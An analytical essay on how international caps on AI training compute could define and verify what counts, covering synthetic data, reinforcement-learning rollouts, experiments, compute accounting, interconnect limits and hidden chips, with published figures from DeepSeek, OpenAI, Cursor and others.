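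Finally, the draft's restrictions on research also cover training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds. To verify compliance, states would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and rely on intelligence and whistleblowers. This evidence is probably no firmer than the evidence for a declared figure on data generation. The draft's count is easier to check partly because Scher and colleagues have put the harder questions in other articles of the draft.

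### A test for borderline computation

Erben and colleagues draw a more precise line than the draft does. They wrote for the EU's notification threshold and recommend counting by default, so they are not arguing for a narrow rule as such. In doubtful cases, they would count a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on the model's current state.

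| Computation | Updates the final model? | Creates inputs that depend on its current state? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Self-play | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reference probabilities in preference tuning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collecting and grading answers for preference tuning | No | No | No |
| Reusable synthetic data | No | No | No |
| Discarded versions of the model | No | No | No |

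The second question matters a great deal for self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learnt the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Searching possible continuations before each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, whereas updating the program on that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the updates would have recorded about 0.2 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search as well, because the positions it produced were useful mainly for training that version of the program.

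AllenAI trained Tülu 405B on pairs of answers, a method called preference tuning. A frozen copy of the model first calculates the probability of each answer. Training then moves the model towards the better answers, measured against those probabilities. The frozen copy's forward passes count as training compute because the probabilities are of no use for training any other model. Together with the training, they come to 8 · P operations per token, or about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for 150 million tokens. This is roughly one part in 80,000 of the compute used to train the original model, yet the tuning raised an average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

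Another rule in the study would cover such small amounts. It lets developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20 per cent of the total. If a cap left those operations uncounted, a developer could exceed the limit by up to a quarter.

Generating the answers does not count as training compute, nor does grading them with another model, because a developer could use the answers and grades to train a different model. Erben and colleagues exclude even the answers that came from the model AllenAI was tuning, which depended on that model's state at the time. This suggests that their criterion is whether the result can be reused. Distillation follows the same pattern. The teacher's forward passes count if it supplies its probabilities as part of the student's training, but not if it writes a general dataset beforehand.

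The test gives a clear result for rollouts as long as the current model makes its attempts within the training process and learns from them there. Inspectors with the training code could confirm this. The result becomes unclear once the developer saves the attempts, because the same transcripts can later train another model. An inspector would then need to know which version of the model wrote them and what the developer did with them.

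Erben and colleagues leave out synthetic data mainly because it keeps its value after the training run, which in their view makes producing it closer to assembling a dataset than to training. They also point out that auditing a dataset for synthetic content is hard, and that working out which model wrote it is harder still. One published collection of preference data drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute. These difficulties support the narrow position, although the Commission kept private synthetic data in its count.

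Inspectors need more than paperwork to confirm even the entries that pass the test. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing a hardware-based estimate with an architecture-based one, but warn that this can expose inconsistencies and cannot detect a fraudulent report. A regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to detect fraud. A narrow definition leaves inspectors fewer entries to confirm, but rival states would still have to let them examine the hardware.

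### Exclusions that make a count harder to check

Removing entries from the compute count does not always make inspection easier. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* leaves out recomputation and discarded versions because neither contributes directly to the final model's capability, a reason unrelated to what an inspector can confirm.

Both exclusions would complicate a check based on chips. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips perform 8 · P operations per token instead of 6 · P, a third more than the forum would count. An inspector who started from chip-hours would need to see the training program to know how much to deduct. To exclude discarded versions, the inspector would have to know what the developer will decide later, because a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP looks the same while it is under way whether the developer later releases the model or deletes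 it. The MIRI draft avoids both problems by counting the operations performed and applying its limit to every run.

The forum's other recommendations suit reporting better than a cap. A developer could ignore details that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, and would report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. Separately trained models, such as a chat model and the safety filter that screens its answers, would each have their own total even if customers always used them together. The brief does not mention synthetic data.

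### When developers move the work

States have settled for a narrower, checkable ban before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, made knowing that inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Both countries kept testing underground, and in 1974 they agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons.

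Critics of a narrow compute cap can expect a similar shift. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and their draft lets people keep using them. A developer could use one of these models to write the training data for a new one. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, a site with 100,000 H100s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. In a day, it could use more than three times the training allowance to generate data without adding anything to the count.

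Defenders of the narrow rule can reply that the cap on the training run still limits how much data the developer can use. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a model with 50 billion parameters can process about 3.3 trillion tokens, however much compute went into writing them. The developer can improve those tokens but can process more only by making the model smaller. States also know in advance that everyone may generate data freely, so they can set the limit lower to allow for it. They can't do the same for a rival's secret violation, because they don't know its size. If models improve faster than expected, the head of the draft's inspection body can change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

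This reply is reasonable for a limit as low as 10²⁴, with inspectors examining the code and data of every run above 10²². It is weaker for a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ without those controls, because a developer would start with a larger permitted run and could use new methods to get more out of the data. States would also need to estimate roughly how much capability the uncounted work adds before they could lower the limit by the right amount.

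The freedom to generate data would not benefit all states equally. A state with ten times as many chips could generate ten times as much data under the same cap, so a narrow rule that leaves out data generation favours the state with the most computing capacity. A state with fewer chips might therefore want data generation counted even if its inspectors could confirm only part of it, although a broad rule would favour a state that cheated on the part they could not check.

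## The case for accounting for every chip-hour

Broad and narrow definitions both require inspectors to link computation to a particular model. Inspectors have to find out which model a batch of data helped to train under a broad definition, and even under a narrow one they have to decide which rollouts belong to which run. A third approach would remove this requirement by having developers account for everything their chips do and having regulators limit the share of compute that goes into improving AI. Synthetic data, rollouts, abandoned runs and small experiments would all count against the same allowance, so a developer would gain nothing by reclassifying work from one of these categories to another.

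Inspectors would also have to establish what a group of chips did, which is often easier than the difficult task of showing that the chips did not train a model. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, lets inspectors check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose inspectors can confirm 90 per cent of the hours at a site with 10,000 H100s. Over four weeks, 672,000 chip-hours would remain unexplained. At 40 per cent utilisation, those hours allow about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the 10²⁴ at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. After another four weeks, the unexplained hours would be enough for a violation, so inspectors would need to confirm a very high share of the hours or show that the rest did not go into a single job.

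The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. The most detailed proposals for verifying this come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed in November that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as reported, and that the company has no other compute.

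Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on both checks. For example, a rule that companies may use only older models for their own research would do little if auditors could not tell what each internal chip was running.

Lifland also gives a reason to limit more than training runs. If states delay training but not research, developers keep finding better algorithms and can use them all at once when they are next allowed to train. Lifland calls this build-up a software overhang and warns that rivals could steal the unused discoveries in the meantime. A narrow cap allows this build-up, and so does the Commission's broad definition, which excludes research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. A limit on all capability work would also cover research experiments.

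### Logging and classifying the work

A week after Lifland's proposal, Dean and Larsen published a method for producing such disclosures. A company would first log every workload in a database, recording its chip-hours, chip type and time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Main fields in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
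| Serving customers | Customer's access key, model, tokens, and whether the job feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key, model, tokens, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, and the workload under watch |

One sample entry records a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, along with the employee who owned it, the training script and the dataset. Entries also link jobs to one another, because AI agents now start research jobs themselves and an auditor may need to trace a chain of jobs back to its origin.

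The most useful field for a training count records whether a customer's job feeds into training, since inspectors may be unable to tell this from the chips alone. Dean and Larsen would count output that the company trains on, either directly or after paraphrasing it. But the company fills in the field itself, and if it adds a conversation from March to a training set in June, it has to correct the March entry and the disclosure based on it. Some customers also have agreements under which the company keeps no transcripts, so an auditor would have no text from their jobs to compare with the training data.

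The company would then convert the hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. An hour on an A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-hours (312 ÷ 989) by peak speed at 16-bit precision. A ratio based on memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip generates text, would be different. The choice of ratio can change the reported shares if a company does research on one type of chip and serves customers on another, so Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios.

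Next, AI systems and human reviewers would classify each job. Capability work means anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen's definition covers training, experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, and any internal inference that supports these. Finally, the company would estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

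Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a hypothetical company and show how it might look after moving compute away from capability work.

| Use of compute | Example before | Example after |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference later trained on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
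| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The customer inference that the company later trains on counts as capability work, which brings capability work's share of all compute in the first example to 66 per cent. A caption describes this inference as 2 per cent of the customer portion, but the categories add up to 100 per cent only if it is 2 per cent of all the company's compute. If idle chips are excluded, capability work's share rises to 71 per cent.

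The total has to cover all the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates the compute of five large developers, distinguishes chip use from chip ownership because some developers mainly rent their chips. Renting can help an auditor because the cloud company has its own record of the hours it sold.

### Disclosure and audit

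The company would regularly publish the share of its compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it did not class as capability work, for example 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the compute reported as other work had gone to capability work, 30 independent draws would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including some of it. If the figure was 2 per cent, the chance would be only 45 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise the capability work from the company's own descriptions.

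An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, and Dean and Larsen recommend publishing it through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They do not think this basic method could verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies much more reason to misreport. They especially worry about capability work done on other companies' chips or labelled as something else. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure. That figure is a forecast for a system nobody has built, so it should carry less weight than a measured error rate.

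The importance of the 6 per cent error also depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company reports that 15 per cent of its compute goes to capability work. If the error is 6 per cent of the reported figure, the true share is at most 15.9 per cent. If it is six percentage points of all compute, the true share could be 21 per cent, two-fifths more than reported. Even then, a company that had cut its share from 66 per cent would have slowed down considerably. But an error of that size would be far too large for a low FLOP cap. Six per cent of 100,000 H100s is 6,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days at 40 per cent utilisation.

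### Setting the limit

Disclosure alone doesn't restrict anything, so Dean and Larsen pair it with a limit on the capability share. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year, though they have little confidence in any single detail. They think a year would probably not be enough, and would use it to set up a more durable regime, such as MIRI's international agreement.

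How much a share limit slows development depends on how much research relies on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, responds to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI also has reason to buy more compute to test their ideas, and that allowing for this brings AI's contribution below half. The analysis models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this model, if a company cut its research compute from 66 to 20 per cent of the total and kept the same labour, progress would fall to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58 per cent, of its earlier rate. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because AI systems do some of the labour and need compute to run.

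The rule also has to specify where any compute for safety research comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, expanding safety research delays new capabilities only if the compute comes from capability research. A minimum share for safety could therefore leave the pace of capability progress unchanged, because the company could meet it by serving customers less. Lifland and colleagues avoid this by suggesting two minimums, 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety, which leave at most 5 per cent for everything else.

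The same group has also considered limiting which models a company may use for its research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates a compute cap about as highly as such a rule, or slightly higher, and favours using both if that is politically possible. The cap would slow development immediately, while the restriction on models would do more in the long term.

A percentage does not limit the total, however. A developer with 500,000 H100s and a 20 per cent limit could use the equivalent of 100,000 chips for capability work. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, which is above the highest ban threshold in the proposals for a cap. Two states with the same percentage but different numbers of chips would also have different allowances. An international agreement that aimed to limit capability, and not only to slow its growth,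 would have to convert the percentage into a fixed number of chip-hours.

### What counts as capability work

Inspectors would no longer have to trace a model's ancestry or divide its teacher's compute among its students, but they would have to judge whether a piece of work improves AI at all, which can be just as hard. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capability work precisely. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot gain much capability from internal compute that falls outside the definition, but checking whether companies can do so is much of the original problem.

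*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for such a definition. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Westover and Sheffield note that counting all work by AI companies would meet all three requirements, but they propose a narrower definition so that companies can still use compute for safety research and for customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They would not worry about activities that use very little compute. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest removing the exemptions for safety work and product development.

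Safety research is the most difficult exemption. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety with capability, and they point out that the company will know much more about it than the regulator. They would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of work done under the safety allocation, with limited exceptions. A company could still use the allocation for capability research, but it would pay for the compute and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, small enough to tolerate even if companies used it all for capability research.

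The proposed solution for customer inference that feeds into training is similarly blunt. Companies would agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by outside AI systems. The log would then no longer need to show how much customer inference fed into training, because any amount would break the rule. Auditors would still have to check that the customers were real and that no forbidden data reached a training set.

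A government might want to restrict only some capability work. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed moving resources away from automated AI research that poses severe risks, but left open which activities should qualify. Limiting only those activities would leave more room for useful work, but auditors would have to judge how dangerous each project was as well as whether it improved AI.

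### Restricting what the chips can do

Some researchers would replace the count with a physical restriction. Developers usually train a large model by running copies of it on many groups of chips. After each step, the groups exchange gradients, the adjustments to the parameters, to keep the copies identical. Groups that serve customers can each work alone.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference in bandwidth between training and inference for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters). At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up 1.34 trillion bytes, so a group of chips that sends one set and receives another every ten seconds during training needs to move about 270 billion bytes per second. During inference, a group of 72 chips that each generate 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token,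 needs to send only about 1.4 million bytes per second.

The MIRI draft would allow the inspecting body to require connections between groups of chips to be too slow for training a large model efficiently across many groups. The idea goes back to a 2024 proposal for a "fixed set", a small number of closely connected chips that nobody can easily link to others. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check how much data crosses the group's boundary without reading it or needing to see the developer's code. There would be no FLOP limit, so the chips could run at full speed all year.

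Such a restriction could support the claim that certain compute is "only being used for inference and not training", one of the examples given in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small prototype gives the approach some early support. Scher and colleagues include a similar physical threshold in their definition of a cluster, which covers machines that can exchange more than 25 billion bits per second. At that speed, sending one set of gradients for a model the size of R1 would take about seven minutes.

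The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* covers several further measures. Inspectors could have the fast cables between racks removed, or require operators to clear the chips' memory at intervals so that a hidden model could not build up there. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of customer requests, estimate how much compute all the declared requests needed, and compare that with the chips' capacity. This last check accounts for compute without relying on the developer's own log of chip-hours.

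A limit on connections, like a narrow definition, leaves data generation and rollouts largely unrestricted. The essay calls this a serious weakness for reinforcement learning, where rollouts can take most of the compute, and concludes that the existing prototypes would probably not slow training much. Its author was more hopeful about stricter checks on memory and sampled outputs, and later judged that engineers could probably develop them at short notice. New training methods that need less communication would also weaken the limit, much as better algorithms weaken a FLOP cap.

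### Chips outside the accounts

Hidden chips are as much a problem for accounts and physical restrictions as for a FLOP count. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, acknowledges that the design requires chip tracking that both sides trust. It leaves undeclared data centres out of scope and treats them as more of a political problem than a technical one.

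A small hidden share of compute can matter a great deal. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that intelligence agencies have historically estimated hidden military assets with a median error of about 15 per cent. The author expects chips to be easier to track than missiles, but doubts that other states could rule out a government hiding 5 per cent of its country's compute. A country with the equivalent of a million H100s could account accurately for 95 per cent of them and still have 50,000 hidden, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours at 40 per cent utilisation.

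Lifland and colleagues think auditors working inside AI companies would be enough to enforce limits within the United States. For an agreement between states, they expect inspectors to need more access and checks built into the hardware, because a government can tamper with equipment and supply chains in ways that a company probably would not. The two sides would also have to agree on the auditors. If states had not prepared before they needed an agreement, Lifland and colleagues think each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily.

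## How much compute a narrow definition leaves out

Hidden chips weaken every counting rule, so states have little reason to choose between definitions on that basis. The share of compute that is hard to verify matters more. A narrow cap loses little by ignoring data generation, rollouts, teacher models and experiments if they make up a few per cent of the compute behind a model, but if they make up half or more, the cap restricts only part of what developers do to improve their models.

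According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Fewer figures are available for later models, and several of the best-known do not measure the compute that a narrow definition excludes.

### Shares in models from 2024 and 2025

Erben and colleagues estimated that Meta used 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on example answers, about 1 per cent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used for pre-training. They assumed 1,000 tokens per example, so each example takes 6 × 405 billion × 1,000, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Meta reported about 9,000 training steps. Erben and colleagues guessed that each step used 16,000 examples, which would match the 16 million tokens in a pre-training step. Preference tuning of Tülu 405B took far less compute, about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

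These figures are little help in estimating how much compute a narrow definition leaves out, although people often take them to mean that post-training is too small to matter. Fine-tuning and preference tuning both change the model's parameters, so a narrow definition counts nearly all of the compute they use. It would leave out the work of writing and grading the answers, which neither figure includes.

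DeepSeek has published more about its training compute than most developers. The table combines the Nvidia H800 chip-hours reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero was an earlier version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Compared with V3's total |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | 95.6% |
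| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.3% |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Generating data for R1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 training | 41,000 | 1.5% |

The three R1 entries add up to about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of what V3 took. Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of R1's compute budget on post-training. DeepSeek's own figures suggest that this estimate was about four times too high. The share of FLOP was probably lower than 5 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting during reinforcement learning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. Outside estimates of a secretive developer's compute deserve little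 confidence if they can be this far off for an unusually open one.

Post-training's share of training compute has risen. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the pre-training cost. A year earlier, post-training took 0.2 per cent of V3's chip-hours.

### Figures from 2026

The largest developers have published less. Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A total like this doesn't show how much compute went to each entry, so it can't settle the dispute.

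Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, reports the highest published share. It built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and says that 85 per cent of the total compute went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning, which would be more than five times the compute used by the base model's developers. A narrow definition would still count some of Cursor's compute. For the previous version, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long stage of further pre-training on code, which updates the parameters, followed by reinforcement learning in which one group of chips generates rollouts and another trains on them. Cursor doesn't say how much compute each group used.

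*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has a table of chip-hours by stage for a much smaller project. Of about 53,000 hours on Nvidia H200s, 32 per cent went to supervised fine-tuning and only 1.4 per cent to reinforcement learning. The table excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and the use of models to translate text. Even a developer that published its hours by stage thus left out most of the entries in dispute.

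Post-training also seems to keep growing. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares its cost to that of pre-training in early 2023, when outsiders were losing the ability to keep up. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through problems at length, was growing tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The growth in reasoning training has to slow once it makes up most of the total, because the developer would then need ten times as many chips every few months.

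Small-scale research doesn't agree on what share of training compute reinforcement learning will eventually take. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models and found that the best share rose from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share first rises with the budget and then falls, and pre-training always takes the largest part. Frontier models are far larger than any in the first study, so neither result can support a forecast for them.

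### What a count of updates misses in reinforcement learning

A narrow rule can count all of reinforcement learning or only the parameter updates. The difference depends on how many tokens the developer generates for each token it trains on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) puts a rollout at 2 · P operations per token and training at 6 · P, with an optional further 2 · P for a frozen reference copy of the model. If the developer trains once on every token it generates, counting only updates leaves out 25 per cent of the reinforcement learning compute, or 40 per cent with the reference copy. If the developer trains on only one rollout in ten, it leaves out 77 per cent even without the copy.

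In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) ran experiments on mathematics problems, keeping total compute roughly fixed while varying how much went to generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. With simple scoring rules, a model with 3 billion parameters did best when updates took about 72 per cent of the compute. When a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters scored each step of the reasoning, the best share for updates fell to about 44 per cent, partly because the reward model was more than twice the size of the model in training and so took more compute to read a token than the smaller model took to write it. Counting only updates would have left out about 28 per cent of the compute in the first case and 56 per cent in the second.

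Wilhelm and Kao warn against treating these shares as general. They generated only two attempts per problem and trained a small set of added parameters, which makes updates take less compute than usual. A developer who generates dozens of attempts at each problem and discards most of them would use a much smaller share of compute for updates.

AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case, using about 540 times as much compute on search as on updates. The search found better moves than the program's neural network would have chosen on its own, and DeepMind trained the network to imitate them. Since a forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a training step, the search must have run the network about 1,600 times for every move.

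A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on updates alone would therefore have let DeepMind use 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on search, more than half the highest ban threshold in any of the proposals. Language models are some way below this ratio of search to updates. They run once for each token they write, so to match it a developer would have to generate about 1,600 tokens for every token used in training. That could happen on very hard problems, where a model may fail thousands of times before it produces a solution worth learning from.

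### Synthetic data and experiments

Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training the model. GPT-4o, a larger model, generated the data. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example, but it also describes uses of compute that a count of generated text could miss. Kimi K2's developers, for example, had models write whole practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models also grade and filter data that people wrote.

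Experiments are probably the largest use of compute that a narrow definition excludes. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
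| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their stock-market filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from their FLOP and from assumptions about utilisation and chip prices, so the final runs' share of spending is uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and that model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

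Spending also overstates the FLOP used in experiments, because chips sit idle more often between short trials. OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute for every dollar it spent on final runs. If the chips used for that other research had half the utilisation of those used for final runs, they still performed 4.7 times as many operations. This other research compute includes synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models as well as experiments, and nobody outside the company knows the proportions.

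These figures may be out of date. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. For Anthropic, Epoch AI has only a total for training spending, $4.1 billion in 2025 out of about $9.7 billion in expenses. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a great deal of compute to find the best training recipe before committing to a long run, which fits the 2024 pattern.

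A narrow definition misses experiments for a different reason than it misses data generation. Most experiments update parameters, but in small models that the developer throws away. A per-run limit, like the one in the MIRI draft, allows any number of experiments below it. A developer could run a thousand experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each, 10²⁴ in total, without any of them reaching the draft's monitoring threshold.

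### Small entries with large effects

A definition of training compute can safely leave out a small share of compute only if that share adds little capability. Epoch AI's 2025 critique of compute-based policy, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argues that a small share can now add a lot. Its main example compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

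Some of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answered, so reasoning training doesn't account for all of it. But DeepSeek's results also suggest that reasoning training can produce large gains. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10 per cent to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed that this took 20 per cent as much compute as pre-training, but by DeepSeek's own chip-hours it took about 4 per cent. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, argue that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base and that reinforcement learning produced major gains. If they are right, OpenAI improved its models for more than a year without a larger pre-training run.

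Distillation gives similar examples. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning took about 2 per cent of the original training compute. They add that small models improved this way seem less flexible than larger ones outside the subjects they trained on.

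Running the teacher can take very little compute. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, as Denain and Wu mention. If each exchange contained 2,000 generated tokens and the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, generating them all would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.5% of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. Even a broad definition would therefore add little to the measured total unless it also counted the teacher's training.

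Defenders of a narrow definition can reasonably answer much of this evidence by pointing out that reasoning training works well only on a strong base model, so a cap on pre-training also limits what later stages can achieve. Cursor tested part of this claim by giving three copies of a smaller open model different amounts of further pre-training on code, then putting each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. In the analytical model of training pipelines, better pre-training likewise makes it worthwhile to spend a larger share of later compute on reinforcement learning.

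The dispute therefore depends on how far uncounted work can replace counted work. A narrow cap still slows developers who need both, even though it misses a large share of the compute, but developers can get around it to the extent that they can substitute uncounted work. Despite its critique, Epoch AI, like Heim and Koessler, would keep compute thresholds as a filter, alongside evaluations and rules for whole organisations.

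### Moving work into an excluded entry

The share of compute that a narrow definition would have left out in the past is a poor guide to what it would leave out under a cap, because past developers had no reason to favour uncounted compute. Suppose a developer has 10²⁶ FLOP available and would normally use 90 per cent for updating the model and 10 per cent for generating data. If a cap limits only updates, to 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer can use the remaining 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate data, which raises the uncounted share from 10 to 90 per cent.

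How much the developer gains depends on how well it can turn extra compute into better training material. *More data generation* is the easiest option because developers already do it and need no new technique. A model with 100 billion parameters can train on about 17 trillion tokens with 10²⁵ FLOP. A generator of the same size could use the remaining 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce about 27 candidate tokens for each token used in training, and the developer could keep the best.

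Selecting the best of many attempts works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including a solution (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If it succeeds once in a million, 1,000 attempts have a 0.1 per cent chance. When answers are hard to check, as with long essays or business plans, extra attempts help only as far as the grader can tell good answers from bad ones.

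Generated data can also replace some reinforcement learning. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed this in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation published by Patel (2026). According to a Chinese summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning, between pre-training and reinforcement learning, takes a model 80 per cent of the way to its final form. This figure is one expert's remark and comes without published measurements. If it is roughly right, a rule that counts rollouts but not synthetic data would let developers easily replace some rollouts with uncounted synthetic data.

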